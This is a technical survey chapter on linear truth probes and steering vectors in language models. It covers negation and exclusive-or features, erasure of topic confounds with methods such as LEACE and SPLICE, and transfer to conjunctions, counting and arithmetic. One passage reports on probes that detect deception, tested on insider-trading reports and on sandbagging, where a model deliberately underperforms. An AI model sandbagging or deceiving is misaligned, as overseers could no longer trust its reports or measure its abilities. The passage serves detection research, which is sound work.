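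The layer at which s overtakes d probably differs between models, and Poulis and colleagues report these fractions only for one. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, tested a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, at layer 14, about halfway through. The difference of means for affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones. The sum of the affirmative and negated differences had an AUROC of 0.954 on the negated ones. (Only the sum had negated statements in its training data, so this is not a test of transfer to a new sentence form.)

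The cosine between the two differences was −0.415. If the differences have the same length, s and d are at right angles and d is about 1.6 times as long as s, so d, the direction that reverses, is still the longer one halfway through this model. The early-layer explanation also doesn't fit Levinstein and Herrmann's results, since their classifiers failed on negated sentences even near the end of their model. But those classifiers were nonlinear and the model was older, and either could explain the failure.

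Vicidomini also looked for a direction without using truth labels, by making pairs of sentences that differed in one content word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", mixing affirmative and negated pairs, and taking the direction along which the differences were largest overall. At layer 15, this direction had a cosine of 0.959 with d and only 0.157 with s. The additive model predicts this, because choosing the direction of largest variation gives whichever of s and d is longer, as with the answer letters earlier. Isolating truth at a layer where d is longer therefore requires truth labels as well as a mix of affirmative and negated sentences.

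### Exclusive-or features

The exclusive-or of two yes-or-no properties is "yes" when exactly one of the properties holds. The direction d encodes the exclusive-or of "is true" and "is negated", which is "yes" for true affirmative statements and false negated ones. If activations contained only a truth direction and a negation direction, the four combinations would lie at the corners of a parallelogram, with the two "yes" cases at opposite corners. No straight line can separate opposite corners from the other two, so a linear probe can detect an exclusive-or only if the activations also contain a separate direction for it.

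That might seem unlikely for arbitrary pairs of properties, because a model would need a great many extra directions. Rohin Shah, one of Farquhar's co-authors, had suggested that neural networks might commonly combine features in this way. Samuel Marks tested this in 2024, expecting to prove him wrong. He put "Alice:" in front of half of the city sentences and their negations and "Bob:" in front of the rest, then recorded activations at the full stop in layer 14 of LLaMA-2-13B.

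Linear probes could detect whether a sentence began with "Alice", whether it contained "not" and whether it was true. They could also detect the exclusive-or of each pair of properties, even "Alice" and "not", a combination with no obvious use. Marks then subtracted the average activation of the negated sentences from those sentences, and did the same for the affirmative ones. After this, a linear probe could no longer detect "not", but it could still detect its exclusive-or with "Alice". The accuracy was perfect or nearly perfect in all of Marks's variations.

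After repeating the experiment on a copy of the model with shuffled weights, Marks rejected the idea that any large network produces such directions by chance as it repeatedly mixes its inputs. He thought it more likely that the model computes many useful features that are slightly correlated with combinations of the two properties, and that a probe can add these up. A commenter suggested that one feature may interfere with how the model computes the other, so that the activation for "not" differs slightly between Alice's sentences and Bob's.

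The effect may be weaker in other settings. Another researcher combined "Alice" with the sentiment of Amazon reviews in a different model. In preliminary results, probes for each property were over 90% accurate, but probes for their exclusive-or were at most 75% accurate.

### Why these features threaten transfer

If every training sentence begins with "Alice:", the exclusive-or of "is true" and "begins with Bob" has the same value as "is true" in every example. A probe will learn both directions, and on sentences that begin with "Bob:" the exclusive-or reverses. If the two directions are equally long, the probe's accuracy falls to chance. The calculation is the same as for negation, but unlike a usual confound, the speaker never varies in the training data and so can't be correlated with truth.

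Marks worried that the same could happen with any property that is constant in training but different later, such as the language, topic or source of the text. Each such property could have its own d, and combinations of several properties with truth could have further directions.

How serious this is depends on the number and length of the extra directions. Suppose ten properties are constant in the training data and all the directions are at right angles to each other. The table gives the gap between the average scores of true and false statements, in units of 2|s|².

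| Directions besides s | Same context as training | One property changes | All ten change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for each property, as long as s | 11 | 9 | −9 |
| One for each property, 0.3 times as long as s | 1.9 | 1.72 | 0.1 |
| One for every combination of properties, as long as s | 1,024 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, changing one property reverses exactly half of the 1,024 directions in the probe, so the gap disappears. If models encoded every combination equally strongly, almost any change of context would ruin a truth probe. But probes often transfer, and they tend to get worse gradually as the test data become less like the training data, as we would expect from the second row. Marks's truth probes transferred well from Alice's sentences to Bob's, but less well from affirmative sentences to negated ones.

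The usual reply is that most exclusive-or directions carry little variance, and Marks's data support this. The presence of "not" appeared in the first principal component of the activations and the speaker in the third, but their exclusive-or became visible only from the sixth component onwards. Shah argued that such combinations should be weaker than the features they are made from, whether the model produces them by accident or because they are sometimes useful.

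*Compressed Computation* (2025) makes the argument more concrete with a small network that has a few classes of neurons. A linear readout can recover both an input and its exclusive-or with a second input, but the exclusive-or needs larger weights. Based on the weights the paper lists for each class of neuron, the sum of squared weights is almost six times as large for the exclusive-or. A logistic regression with a penalty on the length of its weight vector will therefore rely more on the input than on the exclusive-or when both fit the training data.

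The difference of means is also protected from exclusive-or features, because it contains each extra direction only in proportion to that direction's length. But a linear discriminant, or a logistic regression with almost no penalty, can give a large weight to a direction with little variance, so these features are another reason to avoid both methods when the new context is unknown.

The reply also doesn't cover combinations that have a meaning of their own, such as the exclusive-or of truth and negation. This is the largest truth-related direction in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It encodes whether terms such as Toronto and Canada belong together, which is useful for much more than judging negated sentences.

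Several of the confounds in the previous section have the same structure. In Jayabahu's game, the prescribed answer is the exclusive-or of the flag's true value and whether the user is a rival. In Farquhar and colleagues' experiment with Alice's opinion, the property that misled the unsupervised methods was whether the label matches her view, which is also a combination of this kind. It therefore makes sense to start by varying contexts whose combination with truth would be useful to a model, such as whether an answer is expected, requested or agreed with.

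Random variation automatically balances a dataset against many combinations of properties, although Marks doubted that researchers could balance against arbitrary combinations because there are too many. If each property is present in a random half of the examples, independently of the others and of truth, every combination of them also averages out. With N examples, the extra directions leave a remainder in the estimate of s whose squared length is their total squared length divided by N. This only works for properties that vary. If all the training sentences are in English, the direction that combines truth with English stays in the estimate.

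## Projecting out topic and dataset confounds

When there are too few counterexamples to balance the training data, researchers can estimate a direction for the confound and remove it from either the concept direction or the activations.

### Removing one known direction

Let g be the confound's direction, scaled to length 1. Removing it from a vector v leaves:

v − (g·v)g

The dot product g·v measures how far v extends along g, so subtracting (g·v)g from v leaves a vector perpendicular to g. This is an orthogonal projection. Projecting g out of a probe's direction v gives the same score as projecting it out of every activation h, namely v·h − (g·v)(g·h).

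In the earlier example, 80% of the city sentences but only 20% of the animal sentences were true, and the pooled difference of means had a topic part of length 6 and a truth part of length 2. If these parts are at right angles, the difference of means points 72 degrees away from the truth direction. A simple estimate of the topic direction is the average city activation minus the average animal activation. Because more of the city sentences are true, this estimate has a truth part of length 1.2 as well as a topic part of length 10. Projecting it out of the difference of means still leaves a direction only 7 degrees from truth.

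### When the confound overlaps with the concept

If the concept and confound directions are not at right angles, projecting out the confound also removes part of the concept. If their cosine similarity is ρ, a concept vector of length 1 has length √(1 − ρ²) after projection. At a cosine of 0.6, it loses a fifth of its length and 36% of its squared length. At 0.9 it loses more than half its length, and at 1 it is removed entirely.

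How much this matters depends on whether the direction is used for probing or steering. Suppose truth is s = (1, 0), the confound is g = (0.6, 0.8), and each activation is ys + zg, where z is +1 if the confound is present and −1 if it isn't. Balanced data give a difference of means along s. As a probe, s gives the score y + 0.6z, so the confound still shifts the score. The projected direction, s − 0.6g, gives the score 0.64y, which has a weaker signal but isn't affected by the confound. For steering, s is better, as in the earlier formality example.

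Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, tested an extreme case in small networks that compress and reconstruct their inputs. Two features, A and B, pointed in opposite directions. Removing B's direction reduced the AUROC for detecting B from 0.853 to 0.499, but more than doubled the error in reconstructing A. They also prove that a linear map can remove one direction and leave another intact as long as the two are not parallel. However, the map must lengthen some other vectors by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the cosine between the two directions. This factor is 1.25 at a cosine of 0.6 and 7.1 at 0.99.

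### Iterative nullspace projection

Often researchers have labels for the confound but no direction. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, proposed iterative nullspace projection:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the confound from the activations.
2. Remove the classifier's direction from every activation.
3. Train a new classifier on the result, and repeat until the classifiers do no better than guessing the most common label.

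One round is usually not enough, because a trained classifier's weights are a filter, which can point in a different direction from the difference between the class averages. In the earlier example with correlated noise, the class averages differed by (1, 0) and the filter was (1, −0.8). Projecting out the filter leaves the averages 0.62 apart, so a new classifier can still tell the classes apart. A second round removes the only remaining dimension, which leaves nothing of the activation.

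Nullspace projection is guaranteed to disable the classifiers it has found, but other linear classifiers may still work. Researchers can check this by training more of them. For a yes-or-no confound, each round removes one dimension. Ravfogel and colleagues used 35 rounds to remove gender from word embeddings (vectors that each represent one word). A linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network could still predict it with 85.0% accuracy. Ying and colleagues apply nullspace projection to truth, to separate shared truth directions from those specific to one type of statement.

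### LEACE

Least-squares concept erasure, or LEACE, replaces the repeated training with a formula. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess if and only if all classes have the same average activation. For the "if" direction, a linear classifier's average score over a class's examples equals its score at the class's average activation. With a convex loss, such as the one in logistic regression, giving every example in a class that average score never increases the loss. So if the class averages are equal, giving every example the same score is at least as good.

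Making the averages equal is therefore enough, and projecting out the difference of means once can do this. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that, on word embeddings, this worked about as well as 35 rounds of nullspace projection and disturbed the other relationships between words less.

LEACE chooses the projection that changes the activations least, measured by the mean squared distance. It rescales the space so that the activations have variance 1 in every direction, removes the difference between the class averages, and undoes the rescaling. For a yes-or-no confound, this simplifies to:

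h − [f·(h − μ) / f·Δ] Δ

Here μ is the average activation, Δ is the confound's difference of means, and f = Σ⁻¹Δ is its linear discriminant. LEACE measures the confound with the filter f and subtracts it along the pattern Δ. In the example with correlated noise, the mean squared change is 0.61, compared with 1.25 for an orthogonal projection that removes Δ.

LEACE can also avoid the overlap problem. If truth and the confound are independent in the data and there is no noise, the filter for the confound does not respond to truth. In the example with a cosine of 0.6, f is along (0, 1), so LEACE leaves s = (1, 0) unchanged. With noise, the filter responds partly to s, so LEACE removes part of the truth signal.

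LEACE changes the rest of the activation much less than nullspace projection does. To remove 18 part-of-speech categories from the language model BERT, LEACE used 17 dimensions, while twenty rounds of nullspace projection used 360 and still left the categories partly readable. When Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information at every layer of LLaMA 7B, the model's prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE, and to 3.24 with a method that equalises the category averages without correcting for correlations between features. Removing the same number of random dimensions had no measurable effect, so the model relies on part-of-speech information. The second method raised the loss much more than LEACE did, so it must have damaged a lot of other information too.

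### What erasure leaves behind

A nonlinear classifier can still recover an attribute after erasure has made the class averages equal. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) applied LEACE to vectors representing photographs of faces. On new photographs, linear classifiers recovered the erased attribute with an average AUROC of 0.538 to 0.554, depending on the image model, while small neural networks reached 0.863 to 0.903. This doesn't matter for a linear probe at the same layer, but the rest of the model is nonlinear and can make the attribute linearly readable again. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026), erasing a measure of galaxies' spatial extent reduced the variance that a linear probe could explain from 90% to zero, yet one attention step later the measure was almost as readable as before the erasure. Belrose and colleagues deal with this by fitting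 a new eraser at each layer, using activations that the earlier erasers have changed.

The averages also have to match only across the whole dataset, so they can still differ within subsets. Suppose a confound is another exclusive-or feature, adding +g to affirmative sentences and −g to negated ones. With equal numbers of each, its effects cancel in the averages and LEACE removes nothing, but a probe trained only on affirmative sentences could still use the confound. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* reports that LEACE left intact 91.5% to 97.3% of the information that was readable once a second attribute was known.

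### When the confound and the label are correlated

In the earlier example with truth along (1, 0), the confound along (0, 1) and 10% of the statements mismatched, the difference of means for truth was along (1, 0.8). By symmetry, the difference of means for the confound is along (0.8, 1). Projecting the second out of the first leaves a vector along (1, −0.8) with only 22% of the original length. Its angle to the truth direction is the same as before, but its confound component is now negative.

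This probe's score is y − 0.8z. A true statement scores 0.2 if it has the confound and 1.8 if it doesn't, so noise will cause the most errors on the most common kind of training example. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2023) observed this pattern in *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* when they erased the background from representations of bird photographs. With several erasure methods, including LEACE, classifiers did much worse on the usual combinations, such as land birds on land, than on rare ones, such as land birds on water.

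If truth and the confound agree in every example, their differences of means are the same vector, and projecting out one removes the other completely. Nullspace projection can remove nearly as much even when the correlation is weaker. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a maximum-margin classifier for the confound may also use features of the main task, even if the confound's own features would give 100% accuracy. This happens when the main-task features widen the gap between the classes at the examples closest to the boundary. In their experiments, nullspace projection removed more of the main-task features as the correlation increased, until the main classifier was guessing at random.

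If the confound is only partly correlated with truth, a simple fix is to estimate its direction separately among true and false statements. Within either group, examples with and without the confound differ by exactly (0, 1), and projecting this out of the estimated truth direction, (1, 0.8), gives (1, 0). This is impossible at full correlation, because neither group contains both kinds of example. Ravfogel and colleagues similarly train each round's classifier on examples from a single class of the main task.

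### Erasing a confound while keeping a chosen feature

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues propose joint subspace estimation, which fits two logistic regressions together, one for the main label and one for the confound, and forces their directions to be orthogonal. It removes a direction only if that direction predicts the confound better than the main label. On images, this preserved accuracy better than the other erasure methods when the label and the confound were strongly correlated. On pairs of sentences, where the confound was "!!" at the end, it did about as well as LEACE. The assumption that the two directions are orthogonal may be wrong for a given concept and confound.

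Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, instead add a condition to LEACE. Their method, SPLICE, must leave the covariance between the activations and a chosen label unchanged, which is possible unless the label and the confound have the same direction. They used it to remove gender stereotypes about professions from Llama models while keeping factual gender, as in "waitress". For Llama 2 7B, the table shows the factor by which a one-unit rise in a profession's stereotype or factual score multiplies the odds of "he" over "she".

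| Method | Stereotype | Factual gender |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 3.59 | 15.71 |
| LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 |
| SPLICE | 0.79 | 24.27 |

SPLICE strengthened the factual effect here, so an unchanged covariance doesn't mean unchanged behaviour. SPLICE also can't clean a concept direction. The covariance it preserves with the truth label is proportional to the difference of means, so a contaminated difference such as (1, 0.8) stays exactly as it was. It doesn't save more information for a new probe either, since Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters prove that a linear classifier retrained without a penalty makes the same predictions after LEACE and SPLICE. The choice between the two methods matters when the model keeps running with its existing weights, or when the new probe has a penalty.

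### Contrastive covariance steering

All these methods require labels for the confound. Contrastive covariance steering, which Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, uses labelled examples of other concepts instead. To make a vector for one target concept:

1. Calculate the average activation of each class, then subtract the mean of these averages from every activation. Call the target's remaining average δ.
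2. For each class c, calculate the scatter matrix S_c, the average of hhᵀ over its centred activations. This includes both the variation within the class and the distance of its average from the centre.
3. Subtract r times the average of the other classes' scatter matrices from the target's scatter matrix.
4. Keep the k eigenvectors of the result with the largest eigenvalues. These are the directions in which the target's scatter most exceeds r times that of the other classes.
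5. Project δ onto these k directions and use the result for steering.

To see why this can remove a topic, suppose every target activation is 1 along the concept direction, while along the topic direction 90% are +3 and 10% are −3. Activations from many other classes are 0 along the concept direction and split equally between +3 and −3 along the topic direction. Then δ is (1, 2.4), which has a cosine of 0.92 with the topic direction. But the squared topic coordinate is always 9, so the target has no more scatter along the topic direction than the other classes do. The table shows the result of keeping one eigenvector.

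| r | Cosine with the topic direction |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.03 |

With r = 0, the method finds the direction of greatest scatter, which is mostly topic. A larger r suppresses topic because the other classes vary along it. If they didn't, the method would treat topic as part of the concept.

Xenos and colleagues tested this by adding a topic confound to the training data for ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark. They grouped the instructions into five topics and built two equal-sized datasets, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of the examples from a single topic. A language model rated the steered responses from 0 to 2 for the concept, fluency and relevance to the instruction, and the score combines the three ratings.

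| Steering vector | Natural mix | 90% one topic | Cosine with topic, skewed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ without projection | 0.565 | 0.306 | 0.849 |
| δ with the known topic direction removed | not given | 0.583 | 0 |
| Contrastive covariance steering | about 0.62 | 0.543 | 0.071 |

The contrastive method recovered most of the loss without topic labels. However, it requires tuning two settings, k and r, while δ without projection has none. On the full benchmark, tuning them for each concept added 0.14 to 0.19 points over fixed values, and projection added 0.17 to 0.19 points to δ. Much of the benefit on AxBench may therefore depend on being able to score trial responses.

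The shared-scatter explanation also doesn't extend to a dataset with only two classes, such as true and false statements. The centre is then halfway between the class averages, so both scatter matrices contain the same δδᵀ term. With r = 1 these terms cancel, and the method keeps directions in which true statements vary more than false ones, whether or not the two classes differ along them. Xenos and colleagues still report that, with r = 1, a Llama model's combined score for truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA rose from 51.8 to 79.9. Something other than the removal of a shared topic probably explains this gain. They tested only steering, so it is unclear whether these directions make better probes in new contexts.

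### Projection compared with balancing

In the planted-topic experiment, removing the known topic direction from skewed data worked about as well as using data with the natural mix of topics (0.583 and 0.565). Holstege, Wouters and colleagues similarly found that joint subspace estimation was competitive with several methods that reweight the training examples. The choice between these approaches therefore depends mostly on the available data.

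Balancing requires examples in which the concept and the confound disagree, but it doesn't require an estimate of the confound's direction. If the examples vary at random, balancing also reduces confounds that nobody has listed. Projection requires someone to name the confound and label text for it, but this can be other text that has no truth labels. Projection can therefore be used even when truth and the confound agree in every statement labelled for truth, provided that the confound has the same direction in both sets of text.

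Balancing the data removes the confound from the difference of means but not from the activations, so a probe's scores can still shift when the confound changes. Projection prevents this linear effect for the chosen confound, but it leaves all other confounds in place and may weaken the concept. For a probe, it can make sense to balance the data first and then project out any confound that still affects the scores. For steering, the balanced difference of means is usually enough.

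When the confounds are unknown, another option is to choose which directions to keep. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained deception probes for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on role-playing scenarios. They computed the first 100 principal components of the training activations and had a language model read the examples at both ends of each component and rate how well the contrast would apply elsewhere. A new probe that used only the 19 top-rated components raised the AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881 on reports about insider trading, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging (deliberately performing badly). Choosing components with labelled examples from the test domain gave 0.929 and 0.832, with the probe still trained only on the role-playing data. Most of the information needed to detect sandbagging was therefore already in the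 training activations, but the language model's ratings did not identify the right components.

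## Transfer to conjunctions, counting, arithmetic and questions

A truth direction estimated from single facts may fail when a statement's truth depends on two facts or on a calculation. Conjunctions, counting statements, arithmetic and questions test this, but a probe can pass some of these tests even if the model does not compute whether the whole statement is true.

### What each task requires

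"Toronto is in Canada and Lagos is in Japan" is false because one half is false. Let y₁ and y₂ be +1 if the corresponding half is true and −1 if it is false, and suppose the activation at the full stop contains (y₁ + y₂)s, where s is a unit vector. A probe along s then scores the sentence 2 if both halves are true, 0 if only one is, and −2 if neither is. Every true conjunction scores above every false one, so the AUROC is 1.

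However, the AUROC is also 1 for disjunctions, in which "or" replaces "and", because only the sentences that score −2 are false. When only one half is true, the "and" sentence is false and the "or" sentence is true, but both score 0. A probe can therefore have an AUROC of 1 on conjunctions and on disjunctions when each is tested separately, even if the model has not combined the two facts.

A probe can beat chance on conjunctions by tracking the truth of only one half. In Marks and Tegmark's conjunctions, each half is true with a probability of about 71%. The second half is true in every true conjunction and in 41% of the false ones, so a probe that tracks only the truth of the second half has an AUROC of 0.79.

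Counting is harder. "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" is false if one city is in Germany and also if three are. Adding up the individual facts gives the count, but no single cut-off separates two from both one and three, so the model must compare the count with the number in the statement. To check an arithmetic statement such as (37 + 15) − 4 = 48, the model needs the intermediate result 52 and must then compare its final answer with the stated one.

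A question such as "What is 5 plus 2?" is neither true nor false. Researchers can add an answer and probe whether it is correct, much as they would probe a statement. They can also probe the activation at the end of the bare question, but this predicts whether the model will answer correctly rather than whether a given claim is true.

### From one fact to counting over six cities

Poulis and colleagues wrote nine sets of statements that need increasing numbers of steps to check. All the city tasks use the same kind of knowledge, so the harder ones don't require rarer facts. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a probe trained and tested on statements from the same task. The last column gives the share of the activations' variance along the probe's direction at layer 25.

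| Task | Example | Layers where truth becomes readable | Variance along the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact | The city of Paris is in France. | Early to middle | 17.0% |
| One negated fact | The city of Paris is not in Australia. | Early to middle | 13.6% |
| Two facts | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany. | Early to middle | 29.3% |
| Counting, two cities | Exactly 2 are in France: Paris, Marseille. | Early to middle | 3.3% |
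| Counting, five cities | Exactly 2 are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund. | Late, and only partly | 1.1% |
| Counting, six cities | Exactly 2 are in Germany and 1 in Greece: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Berlin, Boston. | Late, and only partly | 1.1% |
| One operation | 37 + 15 = 52 | Late | 1.0% |
| Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | Late, and only partly | 0.7% |
| Three operations | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 | Late, and only partly | 0.5% |

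Probes for the first four tasks became almost perfect in the early to middle layers. At layer 12, the probe for a single arithmetic operation still had an AUROC of about 0.65.

A layer where probes can read truth within one task may still be too early for transfer. The probes described earlier, for example, ranked negated city sentences backwards in layers 4 to 10 but correctly from the middle layers onward. The directions for the first four tasks also changed sharply in the middle layers and then stayed similar, but the directions for longer counts and arithmetic settled less clearly.

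At layer 25, probes trained on single facts transferred well to negated facts and conjunctions, but poorly to counts over five or six cities. A probe trained on two-city counts had an AUROC of 0.57 on five-city counts, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on five-city counts. In arithmetic, probes trained on one operation did much worse on two operations and worse still on three. Probes trained on two operations had an AUROC below 0.65 on three.

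Transfer in the other direction is the best evidence for a shared component. A probe trained only on equations with one operation had an average AUROC of 0.96 on single facts, negated facts and conjunctions, although equations share almost no words with sentences about cities. Asking the model whether each statement was correct raised this average to 1.0. It also raised the average for probes trained on equations with two operations, which had been weak, to 0.96.

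Poulis and colleagues also varied the length of the list to find where counting becomes difficult. The AUROC fell from about 1.0 with two cities to about 0.8 with three, then changed little with four or five. This pattern follows from the cut-off argument. "Exactly 2" of two cities means "both", so the model can treat the statement as a conjunction. With three cities, it must distinguish two from three as well as from one.

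Poulis and colleagues argue that the model's inability to do the task can't explain the poor transfer to five-city counts, because a probe trained on that task can partly read the answer. But the probe could reach its AUROC of 0.82 without an exact count. A rough estimate would be enough to reject "exactly 5" when only one city qualifies, but not "exactly 3" when two do. They didn't test the model's own answers, so it is unclear how often it could count correctly. The harder statements are also longer, which may affect the probes.

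Another reason for poor transfer is that harder tasks require a more accurate direction. The truth direction accounts for 17.0% of the variance on single facts but only 1.1% on five-city counts, while the largest direction perpendicular to it accounts for 29.3% and 42.6% respectively. If a direction from another task tilted towards that perpendicular direction, it would pick up as much variance from it as from the truth direction at 37 degrees on single facts, but at only 9 degrees on five-city counts. The same direction could therefore work well on single facts and fail on counts, even if the shared component were present in both.

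The difficulty with longer counts appeared in all four models that Poulis and colleagues tested, but the largest had only about 9 billion parameters. Larger models may be able to carry more intermediate results.

### From statements to answers

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared eight models, from Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They used four probes: logistic regression, the difference of means, a linear support vector machine (which separates the classes with a wide gap) and a small neural network. For each of six topics, they trained the probes on affirmative statements and tested them on the negated versions.

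| Models | Topics with an AUROC above 0.5 on negated statements |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B and its chat version | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B and its chat version | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B and its instruct version | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 of 6 |

They then trained probes on all the single-fact statements, affirmative and negated, and tested them on conjunctions and disjunctions. In Llama-3.1-8B, all four probes had an AUROC above 0.5 on both, but did better on conjunctions than on disjunctions for three topics: animals, chemical symbols and Spanish translations. The training data included every fact in the test, so only the sentence form was new.

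An AUROC above 0.5 is weak evidence of transfer here, because a probe that reads only one half of a conjunction could reach 0.79. The difference in AUROC between "and" and "or" is more informative, because the sum (y₁ + y₂)s would work equally well for both. This difference may arise because the direction partly encodes whether the sentence contains an error. A conjunction is true exactly when it contains no errors, but a true disjunction can have a false half. If each half of a disjunction is false with a probability of 71%, a probe that only detects errors has an AUROC of 1 on conjunctions but 0.59 on disjunctions.

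The same probes, trained on statements, also worked on answers to questions. Bao and colleagues took 50 multiple-choice exam questions from each of 57 subjects in MMLU and paired each question with one right and one wrong answer. For TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, they sampled 20 answers to each question from the model. Adding worked examples to the prompt usually improved the probes' ranking of right and wrong answers. On MMLU, the improvement was almost the same when three of the five examples had wrong answers, so the probes seem to track whether the final answer is correct rather than whether the whole prompt is.

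The probes trained on statements generally had higher AUROCs on MMLU than probes trained on MMLU itself. This may be because the model can't answer many MMLU questions correctly, and the labels for those questions add noise to the training data. The model can usually label simple statements about cities or animals correctly, so they add less noise.

As a more practical test, Bao and colleagues used the support vector machine probe to filter the sampled TriviaQA answers, 55.3% of which were correct. The probe accepted 80.3% of the answers, and 64.1% of those were correct. These figures imply that it accepted 93% of the correct answers but also 65% of the wrong ones. Only about 20% of the rejected answers were correct, so a rejection was much more informative than an acceptance. The team kept the probability threshold of 0.5 from the statement-trained probe, so a stricter threshold might filter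 better.

### Whether the model matters more than the probe

Bao and colleagues conclude that the failure on negation that Levinstein and Herrmann found came from the language model, not from the probing method. From Llama-2-13B-Chat onwards, the four probes performed about equally well, while the results varied between models. Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B also support this conclusion, because they are about the same size but the probes transferred to negated statements on four topics in Mistral-7B and on none in Llama-2-7B. The probes also can't create a truth direction by themselves. In a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights, they had AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.58 on new statements about animals, compared with 1.0 in the trained model.

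But the probes are similar partly because of the experiment's design. All four learned only from affirmative statements, which determine s + d but not s. They had no information favouring s over d, so they were likely to succeed or fail together. The comparison therefore doesn't rule out that better data or a better estimator could help. In Marks and Tegmark's experiments, adding statements of the opposite form improved transfer within the same model.

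Bao and colleagues chose which layer to probe in the same way as Bürger and colleagues, which led them to layer 12 or 13 in the 8-billion-parameter models. At those layers, the direction that reverses is still about as strong as the general one, so probing a few layers later might have raised the number of successful topics.

More capable models also don't do better on every test. In Marks and Tegmark's results, as listed by Garg, accuracy on transfer from "larger than" to "smaller than" rose from 7% in the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model to 55% in the 70-billion-parameter one. But transfer from city sentences to their negations got worse, as noted earlier. Transfer clearly depends on the model, but a failure at one layer of one model, with one-sided training data, doesn't show that the model lacks a general truth direction.

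### Transfer between eighteen datasets

The forum post *How well do truth probes generalise?* compares probes more broadly in a single model, Llama-2-13b-chat. It combines eight datasets from Burns and colleagues, such as film reviews and news articles, with five sets of multiple-choice questions from Zou and colleagues and five sets of statements from Marks and Tegmark. Testing every probe on every dataset took about 25,000 evaluations.

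Probes up to layer 9 did poorly. From layer 13 onwards, 36% of the probes recovered, on average, more than 80% of the achievable accuracy (that of the best probe trained on the test dataset). This is less impressive for difficult datasets, because if the best probe is right 62% of the time on a yes-or-no task, guessing recovers 81% of its accuracy. When asked about this, the post's author replied that the best probes' accuracies seemed sensible, but did not publish them all. Most datasets also only required a probe to rank the right answer above the wrong ones for the same question, so it didn't need a cut-off that worked across questions.

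Probes transferred best between datasets from the same paper. Each paper used its own question format, so this could reflect the format as much as the subject. For example, Zou and colleagues' prompts end with a phrase about whether the answer is plausible, while the other prompts end with the answer or statement itself.

Surprisingly, the conjunctions of city statements were the best training data of all 18 datasets, far ahead of Marks and Tegmark's other statements. The achievable accuracy on the conjunctions was 99.3%, so they were not a difficult dataset, as the author had first suspected. Difficulty also wouldn't explain why probes trained on them did well on other datasets.

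Samuel Marks replied that he found this surprising and had no good explanation. He suggested that conjunctions may help distinguish truth from the narrower property of being a correctly recalled fact. Disjunctions had never transferred well in his experiments, and he didn't know why. The post's author replied with a detail missing from the post: the sets of plain statements included their negations, but the conjunctions and disjunctions did not. In Marks's experience with the 13-billion-parameter model, adding negations usually improved transfer to other negated statements but made transfer to affirmative ones slightly worse. This could explain why the plain statements did badly, but not why conjunctions did so much better than disjunctions.

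That gap would be consistent with a direction that partly detects errors. The strength of the signal may also have helped, since each probe was trained on only 400 questions. Poulis and colleagues found that the truth direction accounted for more of the variance in conjunctions than in any other task, although they used a newer model.

### Three explanations for weak transfer

When a probe fails on a new task, the model may have no direction that both tasks share. Or it may have a shared direction that the probe missed, perhaps because the training data mixed that direction with a context-specific component. It is also possible that the model has not yet computed the answer at that layer. Two more probes can help distinguish these cases.

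| Explanation | New linear probe trained on the failed task, same layer | Direction fitted to several other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No shared direction | Works | Fails |
| The first probe missed it | Works | Works |
| Answer not worked out yet | Fails, but may work at a later layer | Fails, but may work at a later layer |

The tasks used to find a shared truth direction must not include the one where transfer failed. If each task has its own truth direction and these are at right angles, their sum works on every task that went into it, even though the tasks share no truth direction.

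A new probe can also succeed for the wrong reason. In early layers, a probe trained only on negated city sentences can classify them almost perfectly by detecting whether the city and country belong together and reversing the answer. The test set should therefore include both affirmative and negated sentences.

Arithmetic provides the clearest evidence that the answer may appear only in late layers. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025) tested the 26-layer model Gemma 2 2B on three-digit additions such as 327 + 471. At layer 5, small neural networks could read the digits of the two numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy. But probes could read the first digit of the correct sum with more than 90% accuracy only in the last few layers. If the probes had been doing the addition themselves, they should have succeeded as soon as the two numbers were readable.

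The same experiment shows that a probe can miss information that is present. A linear probe that predicted the digit as a position along one direction failed at every layer, because the model arranges the ten digits roughly in a circle and no single direction can put them in numerical order. Logistic regression with a separate direction for each digit succeeded, and so did a probe that read the digit as an angle in a plane.

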